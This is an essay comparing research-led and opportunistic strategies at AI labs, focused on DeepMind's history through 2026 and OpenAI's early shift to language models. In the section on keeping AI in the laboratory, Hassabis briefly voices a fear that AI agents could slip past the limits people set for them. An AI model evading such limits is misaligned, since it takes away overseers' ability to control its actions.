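# Research-led and opportunistic strategies among organisations building advanced AI

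## What separates a research-led strategy from an opportunistic one

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They hire from the same pool of researchers and now use broadly similar methods, but how they decide what to work on differs a good deal between companies and within one company over time.

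An organisation with a research-led strategy chooses projects to answer scientific questions, and gives them time and money before it expects a product. Much of its work is fundamental research, which seeks new methods or understanding without a particular product in mind. An organisation with an opportunistic strategy chooses projects based on what currently works, sells or attracts funding, and switches quickly when that changes. "Opportunistic" is not a criticism here, because dropping a method that has stopped working is often sensible, and a laboratory can waste years by refusing to do so.

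Research-led and opportunistic strategies are the ends of a scale, and organisations move along it in both directions. OpenAI began close to the research end. Its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) described a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" that would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Seven years later it launched ChatGPT and became a consumer company. Facebook (now Meta) had moved the other way. It was already a large social network funded by advertising when it opened a laboratory for basic research, Facebook AI Research (FAIR), in late 2013. Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023) describes Mark Zuckerberg travelling to an academic conference to recruit for the laboratory, and attributes its results partly to its freedom to do exploratory work.

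### Why organisations drift towards what already works

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, the management theorist James March (1991) divided what organisations do with their resources into exploration (search, experiment, risk-taking and discovery) and exploitation (refinement, efficiency and the use of existing knowledge). Every organisation needs both, but they compete for the same money and people. A firm that only explores collects half-developed ideas and never gets good at anything, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a merely adequate method.

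March thought organisations tend to drift towards exploitation without anyone deciding against research. The returns from exploitation come sooner, are more certain, and fall closer to the people who did the work, so an organisation that learns from its own results mostly learns to exploit. Practice at an activity also makes success at it more likely, and success encourages more practice. An organisation can therefore become so skilled at an inferior method that it doesn't adopt a better one it has barely tried.

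Copying adds to the drift away from exploration. *The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) points out that a successful discovery tends to spread to everyone, while the explorer bears the cost of its failures alone. The best plan for a single firm is therefore often to let others explore and then exploit what they find, but if every firm did this, there would be no new discoveries to copy.

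March also described a force in the opposite direction, which appears when many organisations compete to finish first. A wider spread of possible results then helps, because only an exceptionally good result can win. Suppose every organisation's result is a random draw from the same bell curve, and one organisation then doubles the variance of its results without improving the average. Its chance of winning against one rival stays at 50 per cent, but against ten rivals it rises from about 9 per cent to about 16. Organisations with low averages have the most reason to gamble like this, and March argued that their gambling forces stronger competitors to do the same.

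In this model, it is rational for an organisation that is behind to try an unusual research programme, but equally rational for it to build an enormous data centre or make any other large bet. The model therefore gives no reason to prefer research in particular.

March's distinction between exploration and exploitation fits the two strategies only roughly. He counted flexibility and the search for new markets as exploration, and an opportunistic company may do plenty of both. A research-led laboratory can spend ten years refining a favoured method, which is exploitation. His argument applies most directly to the delay and uncertainty before work produces results, and a research-led organisation is clearly more exposed to both.

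### How a language model is made, and who can afford one

Most of these companies now build large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text. A neural network is a long series of calculations with adjustable numbers called parameters, and these models have billions of them. Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the network predicts the next piece of a text. An automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct continuation slightly more probable, then repeats this across the rest of the training text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving mathematical problems or writing computer programs, a person or a piece of software scores the attempts, and the procedure makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

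Both stages consume compute, the computing power that companies use to train, test and run models. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told the podcast interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that companies loved pre-training because it offered "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". Pre-training a larger network with more data and more compute improves the model fairly predictably. Paying researchers to come up with something new gives no such assurance.

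This is usually called scaling, which means improving models by using more compute and data with broadly the same method. In March's terms, it is exploitation with a huge budget. Sutskever dated the "age of scaling" from about 2020 to 2025, after an age of research that began in 2012, and expected research to return because the supply of text is finite. He runs a company whose funding depends on that forecast, which is a reason to discount it somewhat. His explanation of why scaling attracted money is more persuasive because it does not rely on a prediction.

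Early advances needed little equipment. By Sutskever's account, AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in neural networks, ran on two graphics processors. The experiments behind the Transformer, the 2017 design that today's language models are based on, used at most 64. When OpenAI's donors pledged $1 billion in 2015, it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion, about nine times OpenAI's founding pledge, in the first half of 2026.

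Few sources of money are that large. A laboratory can raise money from investors, earn it from customers, or belong to a rich parent company, as DeepMind belongs to Google. Most of the big laboratories combine these, and some investors are also suppliers. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* lists Amazon and Google among both Anthropic's top shareholders and the suppliers it pays for computing.

It is less clear whether research itself needs such sums, and Sutskever argued to Patel that it does not. He said that proving a new idea rarely takes the largest computer available, and that his rivals use much of their compute for inference (running finished models for users) and devote much of their research effort to product features. He concluded that SSI's $3 billion went further than it seemed to. Patel objected that, by public estimates, OpenAI alone spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments.

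Anthropic's share prospectus later supplied firmer figures. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, while at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. That total combines exploratory research with training the next model, so Sutskever may still be right about how much compute the exploratory part needs, even though serving customers does not use most of Anthropic's. SSI has since sought more compute itself. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported that Nvidia had taken a substantial stake, and that SSI expected the money to increase its compute tenfold within a year.

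### Age is a separate matter

It is tempting to read an organisation's strategy off its age, with old laboratories doing science and new ones chasing money, or the reverse. The founding dates are these:

- 2010: DeepMind
- 2013: Facebook AI Research
- 2015: OpenAI
- 2021: Anthropic
- 2023: xAI and DeepSeek
- 2024: Safe Superintelligence

FAIR is the second oldest. Meta still described it as a home for exploratory research on the lab's tenth anniversary, but in 2025 the company backed a new model-building team. Late that year FAIR's founding director, Yann LeCun, announced that he would leave to launch a start-up, Reuters reported. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the youngest on the list and began as research-led as a company can be. It states on its website that it has one goal and one product, and that its business model keeps its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

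Young companies also differ in how soon they release products. Neolabs are start-ups led by well-known researchers and funded for long-term AI research before they have a significant product. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 per cent had released anything commercial, but that still leaves a sizeable minority with something to sell within about two years.

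Co-founders of the same lab can have different aims for AGI. Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, as he recalled in a post for DeepMind. Hassabis still runs it, and Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI division. According to Digital Watch's *Competing visions of AGI emerge at Google DeepMind and Microsoft*, Hassabis presents AGI as a tool for problems such as fusion energy and new materials, while Suleyman presents it as an economic force that should arrive as controllable, reliable products.

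Age probably has some indirect effect, because the self-reinforcing skills in March's account take time to build and an older company has more customers and habits to protect. But this is a tendency, and it can set in early, so any statement about where an organisation sits on the scale needs a date. When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to build superintelligence without selling anything on the way, Sutskever answered "Maybe". Nine months later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company, then two years old, might soon show a product.

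### Five questions for every case

Mission statements are a poor guide to strategy, because nearly all of them mention both science and usefulness. Five more practical questions do better.

1. Who chooses the research? It may be the researchers themselves, a scientific director, or the people responsible for a product. March gave a theoretical reason to care. He simulated 50 people and an organisation's shared set of beliefs, each learning from the other about 30 facts. The shared beliefs ended up most accurate when the organisation learned quickly from its best-informed members and the members were slow to adopt the official view. A laboratory whose recruits fall into line at once has little to learn from them.

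2. Who pays, and on what terms? OpenAI's first donors wanted no financial return. Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, according to Daily Sabah, and owes many of the payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Commitments like that narrow the choice of projects, whatever the founders would prefer.

3. How long may work run without a product? Asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said that it was concentrating on research and that "the answer to that question will reveal itself". Investors who accept this have bought the laboratory time. A parent company can grant the same time and withdraw it in one budget round.

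4. What does the organisation publish? Publication is a weaker sign than it looks. Sutskever co-wrote the 2015 announcement that encouraged OpenAI's researchers to publish. Ten years later, at a company still more devoted to research, he declined to explain his main idea to Patel, on the grounds that people no longer discuss all machine-learning ideas freely. Secrecy of this kind may protect a discovery. It also keeps outsiders from finding out whether there is one.

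5. What makes the leadership change course? The cause may be an experimental result, a rival's release, a shortage of money or a change of owner. Sutskever named two possible causes in advance: superintelligence might take longer than he hoped, and there is value in letting the world see powerful AI at work. A laboratory that turns because an experiment failed is still following its research. One that turns because a competitor's product sold well has moved towards the opportunistic end, even if the new work is excellent science.

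### What seven cases can prove

The evidence below comes from DeepMind within Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and the neolabs. Nearly all of them are famous, which is the first difficulty in drawing lessons from them. Jerker Denrell, a scholar of organisations, studied what happens when people learn from survivors (summarised in Stanford GSB, 2004). He reasoned that risky strategies tend to end very well or very badly, while cautious ones end in the middle. Firms that end badly close or change their approach, and information about what they tried becomes scarce.

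Suppose 100 laboratories make a bold bet and 100 play it safe. Ten of the bold ones do extremely well and ninety close, while the safe ones all do moderately well. Someone who surveys the field later will find 110 laboratories and see that the ten best all made the bold bet. They may conclude that other laboratories should do the same, even though nine in ten of those that made the bet closed.

Accounts of research-led strategy can leave out the organisations for which it failed. Vicarious and Numenta, for example, were ambitious start-ups built around fundamental AI research, and neither turned that research into a successful product. Accounts of successful laboratories can also leave out their failed projects. In its anniversary account of FAIR, Meta acknowledges that hundreds of ideas came to nothing for every breakthrough, but it names the breakthroughs and not the failures.

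The cases cannot establish how likely either strategy is to succeed. They can show that something is possible, such as a company without a product raising billions of dollars, and a single counterexample can disprove the claim that research-led laboratories always lose or always win. Reliable dates can also establish whether funding or research changed first. Separating the effect of strategy from those of money, timing and talent is much harder with only seven cases, especially because they are not independent. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, OpenAI's first research director founded SSI, and all seven organisations watch one another's releases.

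The sources are slanted. Levinthal and March observed that organisations interpret their history politically, to assign or escape responsibility, and companies' anniversary and founding statements are best read that way. These statements are decent evidence of what leaders intended but weak evidence of what staff were free to do. Much of the evidence about staff freedom comes from employees who speak anonymously, and they have reason to. Infobae's *Una startup de IA que ni cumple un mes alcanzó una valuación* (2026) describes OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, whom the company accused of misusing confidential information. The three rejected the accusation in an open letter and warned that colleagues might now be afraid to voice concerns. But readers usually cannot tell whether an unnamed source ran the project in question or lost an argument about it. Where such an account conflicts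 with a financial filing or a dated release, the document deserves more weight.

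## DeepMind and Google: a long-established research laboratory under product pressure

DeepMind's business plan in 2010 was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Co-founder Demis Hassabis recalled at Stanford in 2026 that this confused the venture capitalists who heard it (McDowell, 2026). *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Hassabis as saying he had expected to have the field to himself for four or five years, at a time when nothing in AI was working.

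### The sale to Google and the freedom it bought

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $650 million, according to Cyprus Mail. When the video journalist Cleo Abram interviewed Hassabis in April 2026, she suggested that he had sold the company because Google would leave it free to explore science. According to the transcript Versolexis published, he agreed.

Hassabis's model was Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. In the Nobel Prize's interview *Demis Hassabis* (2024), he described bringing together specialists in machine learning, engineering, physics, biology and philosophy, and giving them plenty of computers. He said that private ownership made no difference, because new sciences need expensive equipment and a company might as well pay for it.

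Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* draws on a biography of Hassabis by Sebastian Mallaby, who argues that Google's money let DeepMind's scientists pursue open-ended work without worrying much about revenue. But Mallaby also reports that Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman tried to make DeepMind independent. They persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards the plan, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree, but Google kept the laboratory.

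Independence might not have protected DeepMind's research for long. At the rate Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, $1 billion would last about three weeks. An independent DeepMind could have chosen cheaper work, but to build frontier models it would have needed customers or another rich backer. Staying with Google solved the funding problem, but Google remained free to change what the money was for.

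### AlphaGo and AlphaFold

DeepMind's best-known early result was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far too many for a computer to check, and its masters often cannot state the rules behind their judgement. DeepMind therefore had the program learn from human games which moves people tend to make, then search ahead from those moves for better ones. In March 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In the second game it placed a stone where good players are taught not to, and that stone later decided the game.

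AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned without human games. It started with the rules and random moves, played about 100,000 games against itself, and trained a new version on the results. Hassabis told Abram that 16 or 17 such rounds took it from random play to better than the world champion. He once watched it learn chess in a day, and at lunchtime he could still just about compete with it.

AlphaGo had little commercial value for Google, but it let DeepMind test learning methods on a problem with a clear score. Hassabis took its victory as a signal to apply those methods to science. In a published conversation with Manyika, he says he prefers building something that can prove a hypothesis to arguing about theory, and gives AlphaGo and AlphaFold as examples (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026).

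AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional structure that partly determines what the protein does in the body. Finding a single structure with X-rays could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Biologists had wanted to predict the structure from the chain alone for about 50 years, and Hassabis had heard about the problem as a student in the late 1990s.

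He gave the project to John Jumper, who had finished his doctorate six months earlier, as Jumper recalled in a post quoted by Search Engine Journal's *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026). The team lasted eight years, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. The paper on its main system, AlphaFold2, had 29 authors.

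By 2021 the system worked, and the team met to discuss how to share it. Developers usually ran a server, and scientists submitted proteins to it one at a time. At the meeting, Hassabis calculated on his phone that at ten seconds each, the 200 million proteins known to science would take one machine about 63 years, so 64 machines could finish in a year. DeepMind predicted the structures of nearly all of them and put the results in a free database, which Hassabis says more than three million scientists have used. He and Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

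AlphaFold is close to the best outcome a research-led strategy can produce. DeepMind chose a question for its scientific importance, kept a team on it for years, and produced an answer that outsiders could check. The commercial return has been much slower, and AlphaFold's earnings alone could not have kept a laboratory open. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that grew out of AlphaFold, had 18 or 19 drug programmes in April 2026 and had not yet begun human trials. Hassabis describes a protein's structure as one small part of finding a drug.

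### The Transformer and the "code red"

Google's most valuable AI invention came from outside DeepMind. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and other Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer. A Transformer builds a numerical description of each word from the words around it, and learns how much weight to give each of them. Earlier language networks mostly read a text one word at a time, but a Transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics processors and makes very large networks practical to train.

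Anyone could read the paper and build on it. Google built on it internally but held back from releasing the results, and in 2021 Shazeer left to found a chatbot company, Character.AI. Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator* (2026) says he left because Google was slow to release products. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022.

Hassabis told Abram that the leading laboratories had all been experimenting with such systems, and that he had thought language might need one, two or three more breakthroughs. He said that people who build a system see its faults all day, and that he had not realised how useful the public would find a chatbot that made things up. He credited OpenAI with scaling the technology and releasing it. His account is plausible, and OpenAI was surprised too, but it leaves out that Google earned its money from search, and that a machine that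 answered questions directly might damage that business.

Publishing the Transformer only partly explains why Google lost the lead. Publication gave rivals the design, but Google had the same design, several of its inventors, and five years to make a product from it.

In late 2022 Google declared a "code red", an internal emergency, because it feared for its search business. Ahmed reports that Hassabis said "This is war" in response to ChatGPT.

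### One laboratory, and fewer papers

Google had two main AI laboratories at the time. Google Brain, which Jeff Dean had co-founded in 2011, worked closely with the parent company, while DeepMind kept more distance. In April 2023 Google merged them as Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Hassabis explained the merger to employees in *Google DeepMind*. Pichai wrote that the new unit's research would power the company's next products, and that Dean's first project would be a series of models able to handle several kinds of data. These models became Gemini.

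In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis asked for more speed and simpler decisions. He promised research and products in the same sentence, added a vice-president of product to his leadership team, and set up a scientific board to oversee the research. The announcement is perhaps the clearest marker of DeepMind's move towards the opportunistic end of the scale. Google had changed both the organisation and its purpose within five months of a rival's product selling well.

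In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had begun holding some papers back for six months and requiring several approvals before researchers could publish, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Some of the seven current and former DeepMind scientists the newspaper spoke to said the company was reluctant to release work that might help competitors or make Gemini look weak. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the company held back research exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which suggests that it was protecting more than its inventions.

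DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, doubted that Google would release something like AlphaFold as readily under the new rules. But the embargo covered strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, so it mainly restricted research in areas where Google was competing for customers. DeepMind has since released AlphaGenome, which predicts whether a change in DNA is likely to cause disease.

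Such an embargo probably would not have preserved Google's advantage from the Transformer. ChatGPT came out five years after the paper, so a six-month delay would have changed little. A short embargo helps a company that is ready to use its own discoveries, and Google was not ready in 2017.

### Whether AI should have stayed in the laboratory

Hassabis has said that this is not how he wanted AI to develop. He told The Guardian in 2025 that, if it had been up to him, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". When Abram read the remark back to him, he stood by it and explained the alternative he had in mind.

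The best scientists would have built AGI together in something like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many governments fund jointly. They would have made sure they understood each step before taking the next, even if that took ten or twenty years longer. The public would not have had to wait that long to benefit, because the same laboratories could have used their methods to make single-purpose systems for finding medicines, materials and sources of energy.

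Hassabis also listed benefits of early release. Progress is much faster. The public can use systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, and society can get used to AI gradually instead of meeting AGI all at once. Developers also learn things about their systems from millions of users that they could not learn from in-house testing.

The last of these is the hardest to reconcile with his proposal. The main reason for a CERN-like project is to understand AI before it becomes dangerous, and he concedes that a developer cannot fully understand a system until a great many people have used it. A joint laboratory could recruit outside testers, but if it needed millions of them, it would in effect be releasing the system. Speed brings useful systems sooner, but Hassabis fears that within a few years AI agents may slip past the limits people set for them, and faster development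 would leave less time to prevent that.

His hopes for narrow systems are based heavily on AlphaFold, which had an unusually suitable problem because it addressed one well-defined question and scientists could compare its answers with structures they had already measured. Curing cancer involves many problems. Even designing one drug means choosing a target, finding a compound that attaches to it, and checking that the compound does not interfere with some 20,000 other human proteins. AlphaFold is excellent evidence that a narrow system can do important science, but much weaker evidence that a few more quiet years would have produced a cure for cancer.

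It is also unclear who else would have agreed to wait. The Transformer was public, several laboratories were working on it, and a single release, which OpenAI regarded as a research experiment, started the race. Hassabis may not have been the ideal person to hold everyone back either. Mallaby told Axios that the usual criticism of him is that his wish to win distorts DeepMind's mission. Hassabis called himself a pragmatic engineer who has to deal with the world as he finds it. His argument is best read as a claim about what governments and laboratories should have arranged together, since DeepMind could not have held the others back just by staying quiet itself.

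### Gemini 3 and the coding gap

The merged laboratory did very well for a while. In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which briefly topped the rankings of Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models. OpenAI then declared a code red of its own. In April 2026 Hassabis credited the faster pace to combining Google Brain's compute with DeepMind's research culture, and to a "startup or entrepreneurial" way of working (The Next Web, *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*, 2026).

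By then Google was falling behind in coding. Anthropic and OpenAI were selling agents that could write, run and correct software over many steps, and the same technology was becoming the basis of tools for office work. In May 2026 Pichai said Google was "a bit behind" in this area and linked the gap to a lack of products for developers.

That month Google also announced Gemini 3.5 Pro at its annual conference and promised it for June, but it missed that date and another in mid-July. *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* (Southern, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that coding was part of the problem. Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro* adds that, according to Bloomberg, Google had changed the model's training data to improve its coding, with disappointing results.

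In the meantime Google released only smaller models, called Flash. Micah Hill-Smith, the head of Artificial Analysis, told the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan in August that the best of these trailed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. Nolan's article, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), also draws on interviews with three current employees and one former employee.

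### The departures of 2026

In June 2026 Google lost two of its most famous researchers, Shazeer and Jumper, within a day of each other. Shazeer had returned in 2024 through a licensing deal with Character.AI, reportedly worth $2.5 billion or $2.7 billion, and was co-leading Gemini. He left for OpenAI to lead its research on model design. Jumper went to Anthropic, and two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him.

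In July the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* notes that DeepMind confirmed it had moved people. Some went to projects built around Gemini, and others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs. The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* presents this as a turn away from ambitious science. Scientific American took a calmer view, saying that AlphaFold had largely done what it was built to do and that scientists elsewhere were carrying the work forward.

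Scientific American has the better argument about the team itself. A research-led laboratory ought to close a project once it has answered the question. Enzyme design, genomics and fusion are also plainly scientific work. Losing the people matters more. By August 2026, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors had left DeepMind.

That count comes from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks researchers through public information. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the firm's other figures. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. In 2025, OpenAI's ratio was 5.7 and Anthropic's was 22, though both were growing from a smaller base. A quarter of those who had left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic.

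A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that hiring had worsened at about the time DeepMind tightened its publication rules. The tighter rules may have contributed, but much else happened at that time. Staff also mentioned large offers from Meta and Microsoft, the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public, and frustration at being behind. Some objected to a contract that let the US military use Gemini on classified networks.

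Zeki also found that specialists in language models and multimodal systems (those that handle images or sound as well as text) made up 19.2 per cent of leavers and 15.6 per cent of joiners. This probably reduced their share of the staff but not their number, although Nolan calls it a net loss. With two people arriving for each one who leaves, 100 departures would include about 19 such specialists, and the 200 arrivals about 31. DeepMind was meanwhile growing stronger in robotics and in machine learning for science. These numbers do not fit very well with the idea that scientists leave and product-builders stay, even if Jumper's case does.

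### The reorganisation of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stopped running DeepMind and became its chair, as well as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He kept his post at Isomorphic Labs. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a division of labour. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, who had been at the laboratory since its early days, took over its daily work as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai. His responsibilities include frontier research, the development of Gemini, and the Gemini app. Dean left the same day to start a company.

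Kavukcuoglu told staff his main concern was delivering the plan for Gemini, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Cyprus Mail reports that a source told Reuters senior executives in Google's cloud business, which sells AI to companies, were pleased. Kavukcuoglu had worked more closely with them than Hassabis had.

Many of DeepMind's staff were less pleased. Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. They also thought DeepMind would be less independent without a separate chief executive. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Another said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

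Google denied this. A spokesperson told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research, that the company remained committed to London, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay there.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Google's messages confirm that DeepMind no longer has a chief executive and that its most prominent advocate of long scientific projects now advises on the models and research without running them. The messages do not show that London will lose staff or that Kavukcuoglu will cut basic research, and his record includes some of DeepMind's best-known early work. The autonomy Google promises will be easier to judge when a long project next competes with Gemini for compute.

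### Too little product focus, or the wrong product?

One explanation for the trouble in 2026 is that DeepMind was still too much of a research laboratory. Pichai's remark about missing developer products supports this, as do staff complaints about Hassabis. One engineer told Nolan that they had never seen Hassabis walk around the office where people worked on Gemini, whereas Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was there and closely involved. Google disputed that Hassabis was an absent leader. The August reorganisation makes most sense if Pichai accepted some version of this explanation.

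The same engineer also gave Nolan a different explanation, that in the summer of 2025 Google was protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat while rivals concentrated on coding. On this account, Google was focused on products but chose the wrong one.

The second explanation fits the dates better. By the summer of 2025 Google had spent two years reorganising DeepMind around Gemini and had restricted publication to protect it. Gemini also did well. Hassabis described DeepMind in his message to staff as the "engine room" of Google, and by August 2026 the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users, far more than a laboratory focused on pure science would usually attract.

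The mistake looks more like the one James March described, in which an organisation's skill at one activity keeps it from practising another. Google knew search and consumer services extremely well. Coding agents looked like a specialist market for programmers until they became the basis of much more general tools. An opportunistic strategy depends on noticing such a change early, and a company with a huge existing business has many distractions.

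Neither explanation accounts for everything. Perfil's *Google retrasa el lanzamiento de Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report in Spanish, attributes delays partly to the number of departments that prepare each release, because Google wants every model to work in search, Maps, YouTube and other products. Several divisions also had overlapping coding projects, and teams competed for compute. Hassabis described this competition in Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, saying that commercialisation means balancing the needs of users against those of training. These problems would slow a coding model even after everyone had agreed that it was urgent. They also come from having too many products, which counts against the idea that DeepMind mainly needed to be closer to Google's products.

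### Gemini 4

Google returned to the top group on 30 September 2026 with Gemini 4 Argon, which matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' main index (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). It was Google's first model above the Flash class in more than seven months, and it came out while its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was still unreleased.

Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 28 October and narrowly took first place overall. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) puts it one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked it second on coding agents, three points behind Opus 5.5, and noted the improvement in an area where Google had historically done badly. Google at first offered both Argon and Carbon only to selected users.

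Google released Gemini 4 Neon three weeks later, its fourth model in seven weeks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), it scored slightly higher than Carbon but ranked third, because OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models in between. It scored 59 on coding agents, compared with 58 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, at roughly half their cost per task or less.

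| Date in 2026 | Google's best model | Standing on Artificial Analysis' main index |
|---|---|---|
| August | Gemini 3.6 Flash | behind at least five other laboratories |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | level with GPT-6 Astra, in the top three laboratories |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | first |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | third |

Most of the work on Argon, the first of these models, must have begun before the reorganisation. It appeared only eight weeks afterwards, and Google had said before the change that it was training Gemini 4. Hassabis mentioned Gemini 4's progress in the message announcing that he was stepping back. The later releases owe more to Kavukcuoglu's period in charge, though how much more is hard to tell from outside.

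The speed of Google's recovery in coding suggests that the laboratory fell behind because it started late rather than because it lacked the ability to build a good coding model. Google drew level within about six months of Pichai's admission that it was behind, despite losing Shazeer and Jumper during that time.

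## OpenAI: a research laboratory that became a consumer company

DeepMind could rely on Google's search profits, but OpenAI had no parent company, so it had to keep finding new sources of money as its research grew more expensive. The money came first from donors, then from Microsoft, and after 2022 from the customers and investors that ChatGPT attracted.

### From many projects to language models

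In its early years OpenAI had no single research programme. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, ran a robotics team, and in *What could make AI conscious?* he discusses that work and the company's programs for playing the video game Dota 2. Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, joined in early 2017. In an April 2026 interview (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*), he compared the OpenAI of that time to an academic laboratory, with many ideas under way and little attention to scaling them up.

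This changed with GPT, a series of language models that began in 2018. Each was much larger and noticeably better than the last, and Pachocki says the company realised it would have to buy enormous computers and develop a science of scaling. It kept doing basic research but started to judge ideas by whether they would scale. In 2021 OpenAI closed its robotics team. When Pachocki succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist in 2024, the company credited him with helping to turn it towards scaling.

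OpenAI began to concentrate on language models while it was still a non-profit with nothing to sell. Its researchers chose them because they were producing the best results. That is a scientific reason, but someone looking only for what currently worked would have made the same choice.

### The 2019 restructuring and Microsoft's money

OpenAI could not pay for the computers it needed with donations alone. It said it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, but by its own later account, it received only about $130 million of the $1 billion its donors had pledged. In March 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the non-profit's board, that could take investors' money and give staff a financial stake. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in.

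Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and OpenAI agreed to run its work on Microsoft's cloud. In announcing the deal, OpenAI acknowledged that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but said this would mean changing its focus. It planned to license some of its technology to Microsoft instead. Less than a year later it was selling software developers access to GPT-3.

In October 2025 OpenAI changed its structure again and removed the limit on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and held about a quarter of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft.

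These dates show that OpenAI's research changed before its finances did, an order that is often hard to establish. OpenAI needed investors because of its work on large language models, and those investors expected the company to earn money eventually.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", mainly to learn from how people used it. A million people signed up within five days. The company later discussed the internal debate before the launch and the surprise that followed in a podcast episode, *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025).

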